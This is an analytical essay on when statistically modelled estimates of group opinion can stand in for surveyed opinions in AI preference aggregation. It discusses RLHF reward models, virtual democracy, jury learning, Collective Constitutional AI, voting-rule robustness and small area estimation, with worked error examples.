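# When modelled opinion estimates can stand in for asked opinions in AI preference aggregation

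## Asked opinions, modelled opinions and the question of substitution

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one ranking, rule or model behaviour. AI developers have begun to use it where people disagree about how a chatbot should act. In June 2023, a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what would make AI safe for the public, according to *AI Risk Prioritization*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to prompts on value-laden subjects. The company compared their rankings with its written rules for model behaviour and adopted some of the changes that the comparison suggested.

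A survey of 1,000 people can estimate a country's average opinion fairly well, but it is a poor guide to opinion in most groups within that country. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's default on a disputed question to reflect opinion in one country. The question is whether a story about a surgeon or a judge should portray the profession as it is or as it would look in a more equal society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. They found strong support in both countries for making AI output accurate and safe, but weaker support for correcting bias and for portraying the world as it should be, especially in Germany. Because opinion differs between countries, the developer can't rely on another country's answer and surveys 1,000 people in the country concerned. Twelve of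 them belong to one ethnic minority, and seven of the twelve prefer the more equal portrayal.

Seven in twelve is 58%, with a 95% uncertainty interval of about 32% to 81%, so the developer does not know whether most of the minority are for or against. The national figure, from a random sample of 1,000, has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. OpenAI's exercise also had small subgroups. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each.

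The twelve answers are asked opinions, meaning answers that real people gave to a question. The 58% is a direct estimate, meaning a group's opinion computed only from the answers of its members who were asked. The developer could also predict what the minority would say from the other 988 answers or from other data, and that prediction would be a modelled estimate. Dividing the minority into smaller groups leaves even fewer answers for each direct estimate. A cell is one combination of traits, such as women aged 18 to 29 with a degree in one region. If the developer splits the twelve people by sex and three age bands, the six cells hold two people each on average. Some cells may well be empty, and those have no direct estimate.

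Statisticians have worked on this problem, which they call small area estimation, for half a century. "Small" refers to the number of people asked, not the size of the place or group. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, explain that direct estimates for such groups are unreliable or impossible, so analysts must use a model to borrow information from related groups. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), the standard tool for public opinion, does this with survey answers and census counts. A newer practice uses language models. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, some companies now ask an AI what people would think instead of asking the people.

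### Measuring the error

Suppose exactly 50% of the minority prefer the more equal portrayal, and the developer could repeat the survey many times, drawing twelve members at random each time. The direct estimate might be 33% in one round and 67% in another, but over many rounds it would average 50%, so it has no bias, or consistent error in one direction. Its variance, which measures scatter from one sample to the next, is high. The standard deviation is about 14 points, and the variance is the square of that, about 208. A model that predicts the minority's answer from everybody else's might instead return 54%, 57% and 60% in three rounds. These estimates average 57%, a bias of 7 points, but their standard deviation is 3 points and their variance is only 9.

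According to *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022), model-based estimates tend to have lower variance than direct ones, but their biases can be relatively large. Statisticians compare the two on one scale by adding the squared bias to the variance, which gives the mean squared error, and taking the square root. With twelve people asked, the model's root mean squared error is the square root of 49 + 9, or 7.6 points, and the direct estimate's is 14.4, so the model is much more accurate despite its bias.

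That ranking changes as the developer asks more members of the group, because the direct estimate's variance shrinks while the model's bias may stay the same. In this example, the direct estimate overtakes the model at 44 respondents. The statistics tutorial *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* gives a hypothetical example of the same reversal, in which the biased method is more accurate only below 60 observations. A claim that models "beat" surveys for small groups therefore means little without the number of people asked.

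Researchers who score estimates for many groups often report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If a model's estimates for four groups are off by 2, 2, 2 and 10 points, its mean absolute error is 4. Its root mean squared error is 5.3, because squaring gives the large error more weight. A model that was off by 4 points for every group would score 4 on both measures. The root mean squared error is therefore more useful for detecting one badly misread minority, and the largest single error is more useful still.

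Both measures ignore whether an estimate is too high or too low, which matters when the groups are combined. In four groups of equal size, errors of +4, −4, +4 and −4 points cancel out in the total, while four errors of +4 leave it 4 points too high, though the mean absolute error is the same. Shared error is error that pushes the estimates for many groups in the same direction. Computing any of these scores requires ground truth, an independent measurement such as an election result to check the estimate against, and nobody has one for most questions about chatbots.

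A careful estimate also comes with an uncertainty interval, and coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value. If an analyst publishes 95% intervals for 20 groups, about 19 should contain the truth, and if only 14 do, coverage is 70%. Bias lowers coverage. If the analyst used scatter alone to calculate a 95% interval for the model with a bias of 7 points and a scatter of 3, the interval would reach about 6 points either side of the estimate and would contain the true value of 50% only about 35% of the time. Adding data lowers coverage further if the bias stays the same, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

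### Four targets

So far, the quantity to be predicted has been the share of a group that holds a view. Writers on AI and public opinion also use "predicting preferences" to mean predicting one person's answer, the full spread of answers in a group, or the final collective decision. A model can predict one of these well and another badly.

A model can get a group's average opinion right while getting most of its members wrong. If six of ten people say yes and four say no, a model that predicts yes for all four of the noes and two of the yeses gets the average exactly right, at 60% yes, but gets eight of the ten people wrong. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the general point that randomly shuffling simulated answers among the people they are supposed to describe preserves the average and the distribution but removes all information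 about who holds which view. They tested digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as one real person using that person's data, and found that twins could reproduce average effects in behavioural experiments while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average.

A model can also predict most individuals correctly and still get the group's overall support wrong. If 70% of a group say yes, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right about seven people in ten, but it puts the group's support at 100% and misses the minority who did not say yes.

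Digital twins of real people have trouble predicting both individual answers and group averages. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested the people and the twins on 164 new outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748 for individual accuracy, while random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.20. The twins' mean answer lay 0.352 standard deviations from the human mean, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people at random (the exact arithmetic gives eight). By that measure, the developer's twelve respondents would do slightly better than a full set of twins. The comparison is rough because it averages over very different questions and a whole sample of Americans, and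 the twins could be better or a good deal worse for one particular minority.

A model can estimate a group's average opinion correctly and still get the spread of opinions wrong. On a five-point scale, a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean as a group where everyone answers 3, but a developer would want to treat the two groups differently. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a subtler example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to make language models reflect disagreement. Members of a group choose among three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model's error is only 0.1 by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions match, yet it predicts that nobody gives an answer that 10% of the group chose.

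Combining groups can hide even more. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size support an option at 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two figures. The model's national figure of 50% is exactly right, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 points. The example is hypothetical and shows only that this can happen, but that is reason enough not to treat a good national match as evidence that a model is right about a minority.

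Predicting a collective decision is a separate task from estimating opinions, because a decision discards most of the detail in those opinions. If 52% of a country favour a rule and a model estimates 60%, the estimate is off by 8 points but still gives the correct result for a majority vote. An estimate of 49% when true support is 51% is off by only 2 points, but it gives the wrong result.

The best case so far for modelled opinions is that they can improve estimates of a group's views even when they often mispredict individual choices. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from an online experiment held during Brazil's 2022 election, in which 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on some participants' choices and used them to predict others' choices from traits such as age,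 education and political leaning. The four best models were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is mediocre for predicting any one citizen's choices. Yet when Gudiño-Rosero took a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, and added predicted choices for a fifth of the rest, the R² between the sample's scores for the 67 proposals and the full group's scores (the share of variation the two sets have in common) rose from about 30% to about 75%. Starting from a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

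Gudiño-Rosero's thirteen people are close in number to the developer's twelve, but they were drawn at random from all participants, and the test was whether predictions could recover the ranking of all participants. The developer's twelve are one minority, and that minority's own view is missing. The Brazilian results are less reassuring about groups, because every model predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without. A ranking can improve overall while the remaining errors fall mostly on the same people.

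Even perfect knowledge of people's opinions would not settle the decision, because somebody has to choose the rule that combines them. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses learned models of individual raters as a jury that votes to select a chatbot's response, and shows that the jury's make-up and the voting rule can both change the outcome substantially. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it.

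### The argument for substitution

People who propose using a modelled estimate where an asked opinion is missing rarely set out their reasoning in full. That reasoning seems to need five premises.

1. *Need.* The aggregation needs an opinion for every group.
2. *Shortfall.* Asking alone cannot supply it.
3. *Prediction.* A model can predict the missing opinion within a known error.
4. *Tolerance.* The collective decision tolerates an error of that size.
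5. *No other loss.* Not asking costs nothing else of value.

If all five premises hold, a modelled estimate can replace an asked opinion in that decision. None of the premises is obvious, and the following sections test them.

Whether a developer needs a separate estimate of each group's opinion depends on the aggregation rule. In a simple national majority vote, a 20-point error about a minority that makes up 1.2% of the population changes the national total by only about a quarter of a point. Separate estimates are also unnecessary for finding preferences that participants share, which OpenAI concentrated on. They become essential when the rule treats groups separately, for instance by requiring a majority in each, because the opinion of 1.2% of the country can then decide the outcome.

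Part of the shortfall could be fixed with more money. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for a survey of 3,488 Americans, which is precise enough for most national purposes. Finding 400 members of the developer's minority by random sampling, however, would take about 33,000 interviews. Pollsters avoid this by deliberately recruiting extra members of small groups, as Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) describes for Hispanic men, non-Hispanic Black men and non-Hispanic Asian adults. This works for a few groups chosen in advance, but not for every combination of traits. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education, ten regions and six ethnic groups already make 1,440 combinations, which is more than the developer has respondents, and each new question about the chatbot's behaviour would need answers from all of them again.

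Many people also refuse to answer. Roughly 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts, according to the survey firm Verasight's report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). Pew's carefully recruited panel has a response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. If people who answer differ from those who do not, the result is selection bias, which a larger sample of the same kind does not remove. This counts against asking, but it supports modelling less than it seems to, because a model fitted to the same respondents can inherit the same bias.

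The prediction premise depends on the model's error being "known". A developer who has a modelled figure of 57% for the minority, but doesn't know whether it is 2 points off or 20, cannot tell whether the decision is safe. Finding out requires comparing the model's predictions with real answers, preferably from the group in question, so the case for using modelled opinions still depends on asking some people. Wang and colleagues build this into a criterion they call statistical substitutability, which is how far a model's predictions reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid conclusion about one quantity, specified in advance. A model might meet the criterion for a national average and fail it for a minority's. OpenAI faced the same limit when it inferred rule changes from its participants' rankings, and conceded that establishing the ground truth would require asking people directly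 about the changes.

How much model error is tolerable depends on the decision. If a bare majority is enough, an error of 7 points is harmless when support is 80% but can reverse the result when support is 52%. A developer also can't count on errors in many small groups to cancel out in the total, because the same model produced all the estimates and may be wrong about every group in the same way.

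The last premise differs from the others because better statistics cannot establish it. Even if the model's figure for the minority is exactly right, the minority's members had no chance to object to the question, give a reason, or change their minds after hearing someone else's. They may not accept a rule that a developer attributes to them because of a calculation. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this worry about its own exercise, in which people did answer, by listing as a limitation that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. A defender of modelling can reply that asked answers are imperfect too, since some people click carelessly and some questions are badly worded. That reply addresses accuracy but leaves open whether a group that nobody asked has had any part in the decision.

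## How AI systems use preferences nobody stated, and how much error the result can bear

In most systems trained on human preferences, people judge a small number of cases and software predicts what they, or others, would choose in the rest. A developer who predicts a minority's answer does the same thing openly. The systems differ in the step at which prediction replaces asking and in the rule that combines the predictions. The rule affects how much error the result can bear, because an error that is harmless under one rule can reverse the outcome under another.

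### Where prediction replaces asking

The most common case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots. Human raters choose the better of two responses. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. Raters see only a tiny fraction of the responses a chatbot could give, so almost every score is a prediction. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats this as a sampling problem, in which each comparison records one person's choice on one issue and training generalises from those choices to a whole population.

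A reward model estimates how raters would judge responses that nobody compared, and those estimates are then applied to people who never rated anything. The model usually doesn't take into account who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which matters little to most users but a lot to the students who need the money.

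Virtual democracy learns a model of each voter, predicts how each would rank the options in a new case, and only then combines them by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried this on the dilemma of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and that must hit one of two groups. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million choices between two such outcomes. For each person they fitted 23 weights, on features such as the number of victims and whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single set, because running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency.

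The gap is widest in the first of these steps. The average voter made about 14 choices, which is fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with 20 voters and 10 features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 choices. With 20 features, accuracy at 30 choices fell to 74.6%. They could not run the same test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows how the real voters would have decided a new dilemma. They could check only the averaging step, where the single model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This check compares two predictions, so it doesn't show whether either matches what people would have said.

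Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that compensates for the shortage of answers by assuming all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's choices help estimate each person's weights. This form of partial pooling improved predictions of the Moral Machine choices.

412 Food Rescue, a small charity in Pittsburgh, is a better-documented case. It passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donors with recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to compare pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and poverty rate. A model learned each participant's priorities from these comparisons. Participants could also write their own scoring rule,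 and chose whichever of the two represented them better. For each new donation, the software predicts how every participant would rank the recipients and combines the rankings. In a test on past donations, it spread the food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

Lee and colleagues' participants gave roughly 100 comparisons each, and the models predicted their choices correctly about 90% of the time. The conditions for modelling were very favourable, since each model drew on many answers from the person it represented, and that person had inspected it. Even so, 8 of the 23 people who began did not finish all the individual sessions. The people who eat the food took no part. The study relied on staff at recipient organisations to represent them, so staff answers were standing in for their preferences before any software was involved.

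Jury learning applies a similar method to content moderation, where people disagree about which comments are toxic. An ordinary classifier learns the majority's label. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a comment that none of them had seen. A moderator then specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws juries of matching annotators, predicts their ratings, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. In a trial, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the dataset's makeup would have had. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications.

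In jury learning, the developer explicitly chooses how much each group counts, whereas in a reward model this depends on who happened to do the rating. A developer could make the same choice in RLHF by weighting raters to match the population. Wu and Bodhwani give the identity behind this weighting: for groups that do not overlap, a population's distribution of answers is the sum of each group's distribution multiplied by its share of the population. Suppose low-income students are 20% of the raters in the Pell Grant example but 50% of the students whom the chatbot should serve. If all of them want the information and nobody else does, support is 20% among the raters and 50% after weighting.

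Weighting corrects how much a group counts but adds no information about what the group thinks. The twelve minority members in the developer's survey already make up the correct share of the sample, 1.2%, so weighting doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the minority's view. If the survey had reached only three of them, weighting would count each person's answers four times, including any quirks.

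Voting platforms leave more visible gaps. On Polis, an online tool for large discussions, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others, but nobody votes on all of them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used Polis to collect principles from 1,002 Americans for training a chatbot. After moderation, 275 statements remained, so a complete table of votes would have had about 275,000 entries. Participants cast 38,252 votes, enough to fill about one entry in seven.

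The software first uses this incomplete table to place every participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes. It then divides the map into clusters of people with similar opinions, which produced two groups in this case. It uses the table again to estimate the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a given statement, although most members never voted on it. Huang and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities to get a score called group-aware consensus. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution (a written list of principles) that the AI company Anthropic was using to train its Claude models.

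Polis can estimate support only for statements that somebody has written and others have voted on. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) removes that limit by using a language model to write new statements and predict how much each participant would agree with them. These predicted ratings are modelled opinions, based on asked opinions the participant has already given. In the paper's main example, the views of 100 people became a set of five statements meant to represent them proportionally. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the approach with a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), and checks the system's predicted ratings separately from the statements it writes.

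Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe this as a change in what language models do, because the models now fill in the table of who supports what as well as summarising it. They also cite a proposal to simulate entire citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the outcomes. They would use such tools to help people find common ground, and they warn against using the output to make binding decisions. Freedman's jury of rater models, described above, gives the predictions more power than that.

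### Averages and majorities

Suppose a developer will adopt a default for a chatbot if average support across twenty equal groups exceeds 50%, and true average support is 52%. The developer has a modelled estimate for each group, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. Whether that much error is tolerable depends on how correlated the errors are across groups.

If the errors in the twenty groups' estimates are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average has a typical error of 5 divided by the square root of 20, or about 1.1 points. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve, the estimated average falls below 50%, and so gives the wrong majority, about 4% of the time. If all twenty groups share the same error, the average is typically off by the full 5 points and gives the wrong majority about 34% of the time.

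Real errors are usually partly shared between groups and partly independent. If a fraction *s* of each group's error variance is shared by all groups and the rest is independent, the typical error of the average is 5 × √(*s* + (1 − *s*)/20).

| Shared part of the error variance | Typical error of the average | Chance of the wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 points | 4% |
| One tenth | 1.9 points | 15% |
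| Half | 3.6 points | 29% |
| All | 5.0 points | 34% |

If a tenth of the error variance is shared across groups, the chance of a wrong majority almost quadruples. Splitting the population into more groups would hardly help, because the average would still be off by about 1.6 points even with an unlimited number of groups. Elections give the best evidence on how large the shared part is in practice, and a later section examines that evidence.

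When true support is 52%, a random survey of 1,000 people has a typical error of about 1.6 points, so asking people would also give the wrong majority about 10% of the time. The modelled estimates do better than the survey if their errors are independent, but worse if even a tenth of the error variance is shared. For them to give the right majority 95% of the time, true support must be at least about 52% if the errors are independent and about 58% if they are fully shared.

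Two of the systems above illustrate how errors cancel. In Noothigattu and colleagues' simulations, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised the share of correct winners from 84.3% to 89.3%, although each voter's model was no better than before. The simulated voters' errors, however, were independent by design. Gordon and colleagues used real ratings. Their model's predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points for individual annotators' ratings, but by only 0.27 for each comment's combined rating. Part of this improvement comes from averaging out random noise in the annotators' own ratings. The remaining error of 0.27 is a reason not to assume that a larger jury would remove all of it.

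Averaging voters' preferences into a single model also hides the effect of choosing one voting rule over another. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that nearly every common voting rule would pick the same winner from their averaged model. The rules agree because averaging has already removed the disagreement between voters that would have led the rules to different winners.

### Rankings and the Borda count

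With more than two options, the developer has to combine rankings, and some voting rules are more robust to errors than others. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied which rules would probably give the same result on predicted rankings as on the voters' true ones. They found that the Borda count, which the food charity uses, probably would. With ten options, it gives 9 points to a voter's first choice, 8 to the second and so on down to 0 for the last, then adds up the points. The result was negative for the large family of rules that follow pairwise majorities. Whenever the majority preferences between pairs of options form a consistent order, these rules return that order.

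The proof of the negative result uses a simple electorate, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 60% of voters rank option A first and B second, with eight other options below. The other 40% rank B first and A last, with the same eight options in between. A beats B by 60% to 40%, a clear win in most elections. Now suppose a model predicts each voter's ranking and puts neighbouring options in the right order 80% of the time. It swaps A and B for a fifth of the first group, where they are neighbours, but almost never for the second group, where eight options separate them. The predicted support for A over B is therefore about 80% of 60%, or 48%, and B wins.

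More voters make this worse. The errors are independent, so they average out, but they leave the true majority winner with about 48% of the predicted vote. With 1,000 voters, the model finds the true winner only about 2% of the time, and with more voters the chance approaches zero. Random errors in individual predictions produce a consistent error in the total because the rule counts only which option is ahead on each ballot, and close preferences are easier to get wrong than strong ones.

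The Borda count depends on how far apart a voter ranks two options, as well as on their order. Swapping two neighbouring options changes each one's score by only one point out of a possible nine, so small ranking errors have little effect. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that the predictions reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required gap depends on how accurate the predictions are. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair changed places as long as the model ordered neighbouring options correctly at least 77% of the time. With less accurate predictions, some pairs changed places, but the risk fell quickly as the gap between their scores widened.

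In the example, though, the Borda count chooses B from both the predicted and the true rankings. It is robust in the sense that the prediction errors don't change the winner. On the true rankings, B averages 8.4 points and A averages 5.4, because 40% of voters put A last. A developer who wants the majority's choice, A, can't get it by switching to the Borda count, and one who prefers a broadly acceptable compromise might have chosen the Borda count anyway.

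The theorem also makes three strong assumptions about the errors: each predicted ranking scatters around that voter's true ranking, predictions are equally accurate for every voter, and one voter's errors are independent of another's. Predictions were not equally accurate in the Brazilian experiment described earlier, where every model predicted liberals better than conservatives. Independence is plausible for the food charity, which fitted a separate model to each person's answers. It is much less plausible when one model predicts everybody, as with MRP and language models. If such a model places an option two ranks too high on every ballot, the option's average score rises by two points regardless of the number of voters.

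Separately fitted models can also share errors if opinion has changed since people answered. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates AI assistants that learn their users' values. At every step, each assistant's model closes a fixed fraction of the gap between itself and the user. Under that formula, a model that closes a tenth of the gap per step stays ten steps behind values that drift at a steady rate. When a whole population drifts the same way, all the models lag in the same direction.

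The Borda count matters beyond virtual democracy, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward models produce the same ordering. The usual training method assumes that every response has a single score, and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response. If raters have different preferences, no single set of scores is right for all of them. The best-fitting scores then rank responses by how often a random rater prefers each one to a random alternative, which is the Borda count in another form. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions, but a developer who uses RLHF has still chosen a voting rule, probably without intending to.

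That rule is based on how often people prefer something, largely without regard to how much they care. Suppose information about the Pell Grant benefits each low-income student by 10 units and annoys everyone else by 1 unit, and 80% of users are in the second group. Including the information produces an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, however many comparisons it has. The rule's ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the disagreement amounts to random noise of the same kind for every response.

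Reward models tolerate careless clicks and other random errors because the Borda count tolerates noise. This tolerance does not extend to missing preferences. When a group is missing or under-represented, every comparison on which it disagrees with the rest is biased, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters reproduces the bias.

### Proportional shares

A developer can divide the outcome in proportion to support instead of choosing a single winner. The most direct version is what Wu and Bodhwani call distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as people in a reference population would. If 52% of a country prefer the more equal portrayal of surgeons and judges, a chatbot following this rule would use that portrayal in 52% of its stories. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this approach from covering the range of views people hold and from answering faithfully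 according to a specified perspective.

Under distributional pluralism, any error in an estimate carries over in full to the outcome. If the developer estimates 57%, the chatbot uses the portrayal in 57% of stories. A small error cannot reverse a decision, because there is no threshold to cross, but a large majority does not make the error harmless either. Errors in different groups can cancel out only if the chatbot uses one national mixture for everybody. If it adapts to each group, a group at 30% with an estimate of 41% receives the wrong mixture, even if the national average is accurate. Most research does not target subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani list 18 pairings of a paper with a population whose answers its model should match. Ten of these concern countries or regions, three concern whole populations, and five concern subgroups.

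Proportional rules for choosing a set of options also have thresholds, though lower ones than majority rule. When five statements represent 100 people, each statement stands for about 20 of them, so a like-minded bloc of 22 has a claim to one. If a language model wrongly predicts that three of the bloc would be content with someone else's statement, the bloc appears to have 19 members and may lose its own. An error about three people would rarely change a majority vote among 100, but if it did, the whole outcome would be wrong, whereas here it affects only one statement in five.

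There is less theory to guide the developer here than for the Borda count. *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) ranks rules for electing committees by how well they withstand noisy votes. It assumes that one committee is objectively correct and that each vote is an imperfect attempt to identify it. Proportional representation is meant for situations where voters want different things and none of them is mistaken. A rule that is good at filtering out errors in the first case might filter out a minority's preferences in the second.

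Proportionality can also apply over time, so that a group with a tenth of the votes gets its way in about a tenth of the decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests such rules on the Moral Machine data, with 100 rounds of 100 options each, where each voter is a learned model of one country. Modelling countries gives more accurate predictions than modelling individuals with a handful of answers each, but a minority within a country then has no vote of its own. Even a group with its own vote can lose out if the model's predictions of its preferences are wrong, because its fair share of rounds may go to options it dislikes.

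### Rules that protect the worst-off group

In the example of the twenty groups, a rule might let any group with less than 40% support block the chatbot's default. If support in one group is actually 30%, the default should fail. But if the developer estimates that group's support at 41%, the group can't block it. The same error moves the national average by only 11 divided by 20, or about half a point.

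If estimates are unbiased and typically off by 5 points, a group at 30% would be estimated at 40% or more only about 2% of the time. But estimates for groups with few respondents are often biased towards the average, and a method that moves such a group halfway from its true 30% to the national 52% puts it at 41%. The same adjustment can make the twenty estimates more accurate overall, but it most changes the groups furthest from the average, and a rule that protects the worst-off group depends on those groups.

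Errors in the other direction create false objections. Suppose all twenty groups are truly at 52%, so that none should block. With independent errors of 5 points, at least one group falls below 40% about 15% of the time, and the lowest of the twenty estimates averages about 43%. With a fully shared error, the chance of a false block is under 1%, because all the estimates move together and only a very large error takes them below 40%. This reverses the pattern for averages, where shared error was the main danger. A developer therefore needs to specify the aggregation rule before judging whether a set of estimates is accurate enough, since independent errors, which averaging removes, can trigger false vetoes.

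Group-aware consensus, the score used in Collective Constitutional AI, is a softer version of this protection. It multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, so a statement with 95% support in one group and 30% in the other scores only 0.29, although the two groups' average support is 63%. If the estimate for the second group rises from 30% to 41%, the score rises by more than a third, to 0.39, while the average rises by less than a tenth.

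Enough votes were missing in that project to affect which statements near the cut-off entered the constitution. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139, of which about 49 came from the smaller group. When 85% of each group agree, the score is 0.72, with a typical sampling error of about 0.05. The cut-off was 0.723 and the median score was 0.70, so a typical error could move a statement with the median score above the cut-off. The most popular principles, with scores up to 0.96, were too far above the cut-off for an error of that size to exclude them. The incomplete table was probably good enough to identify what both groups strongly supported, but it was a weak basis for deciding which statements near the cut-off belonged in the constitution.

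*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, whereas Huang and colleagues chose their score partly to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Both descriptions are partly right. The score protects the two clusters of people who the software found had voted alike. A minority that makes up 1.2% of the population would probably fall within one cluster, and its objections would barely change that cluster's level of agreement. Huang and colleagues could not have checked this for ethnic minorities, because the survey company they used did not let them include race.

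Another approach protects dissenters without naming any group. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people, or the standards they apply, disagree. A developer can then choose responses by the low end of the range. The researchers tested this on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. One version of their method, using the low end of the range, cut this to 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method can find a disagreement that nobody labelled, but only if the raters included people on both sides of it.

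## How MRP estimates the opinion of a group that was hardly asked

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) uses one national survey to estimate opinion in every group in the country, including groups in which nobody answered. First, a regression with partial pooling predicts opinion in each demographic cell, pulling the estimate for a thinly sampled group towards what the model predicts from everybody's answers. Poststratification then averages the cells, weighting each by its census population. Partial pooling compensates for missing answers, but it can misrepresent a minority with unusual views.

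### Pulling a small group towards a prediction

The simplest version of partial pooling is the Fay-Herriot model of 1979. The US Census Bureau needed income figures for places with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants for a federal revenue-sharing programme. Figures based only on the households sampled in each place varied erratically. Using the county average instead removed this variation, but also removed the real differences between places. The model combined each place's own figure with a regression prediction, and its average error was smaller than that of either the sample figures or the county averages.

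For each group, the survey gives a direct estimate *y*, which differs from the group's true value by a sampling error with variance *V*. A regression on known characteristics of the group gives a prediction *m*. True values scatter around such predictions with variance *A*. The model combines the two figures in a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × *y* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *A* / (*A* + *V*)

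The analyst calculates *V* mainly from the number of people asked, but must estimate *A* from the data, as the variation between groups that neither the predictions nor sampling error explains. The weight *w* on the group's own answers rises when more of its members answer, and falls when groups are generally close to their predictions.

Suppose a survey reaches 25 members of a group, and about 30% of them agree with a proposal. The sampling variance is 30 × 70 / 25 = 84, so the standard error is about 9.2 points. The model predicts 50% for a group of this kind, and groups typically differ from its predictions by 8 points, so *A* is 8² = 64. The weight on the group's own data is 64 / (64 + 84), or about 0.43, which gives an estimate of about 41%.

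Across many such groups, the pooled estimate has a typical error of about 6 points, compared with 9.2 for the direct estimate and 8 for the prediction alone. That average mostly reflects groups that lie fairly close to their predictions. If this group's true support is 30%, its pooled estimates over repeated surveys would centre on 41%, with a scatter of only 4 points. The root mean squared error would be about 12 points, which is worse than the direct estimate's. Pooling reduces variance but adds bias, and the bias is largest for the groups that differ most from the model's predictions.

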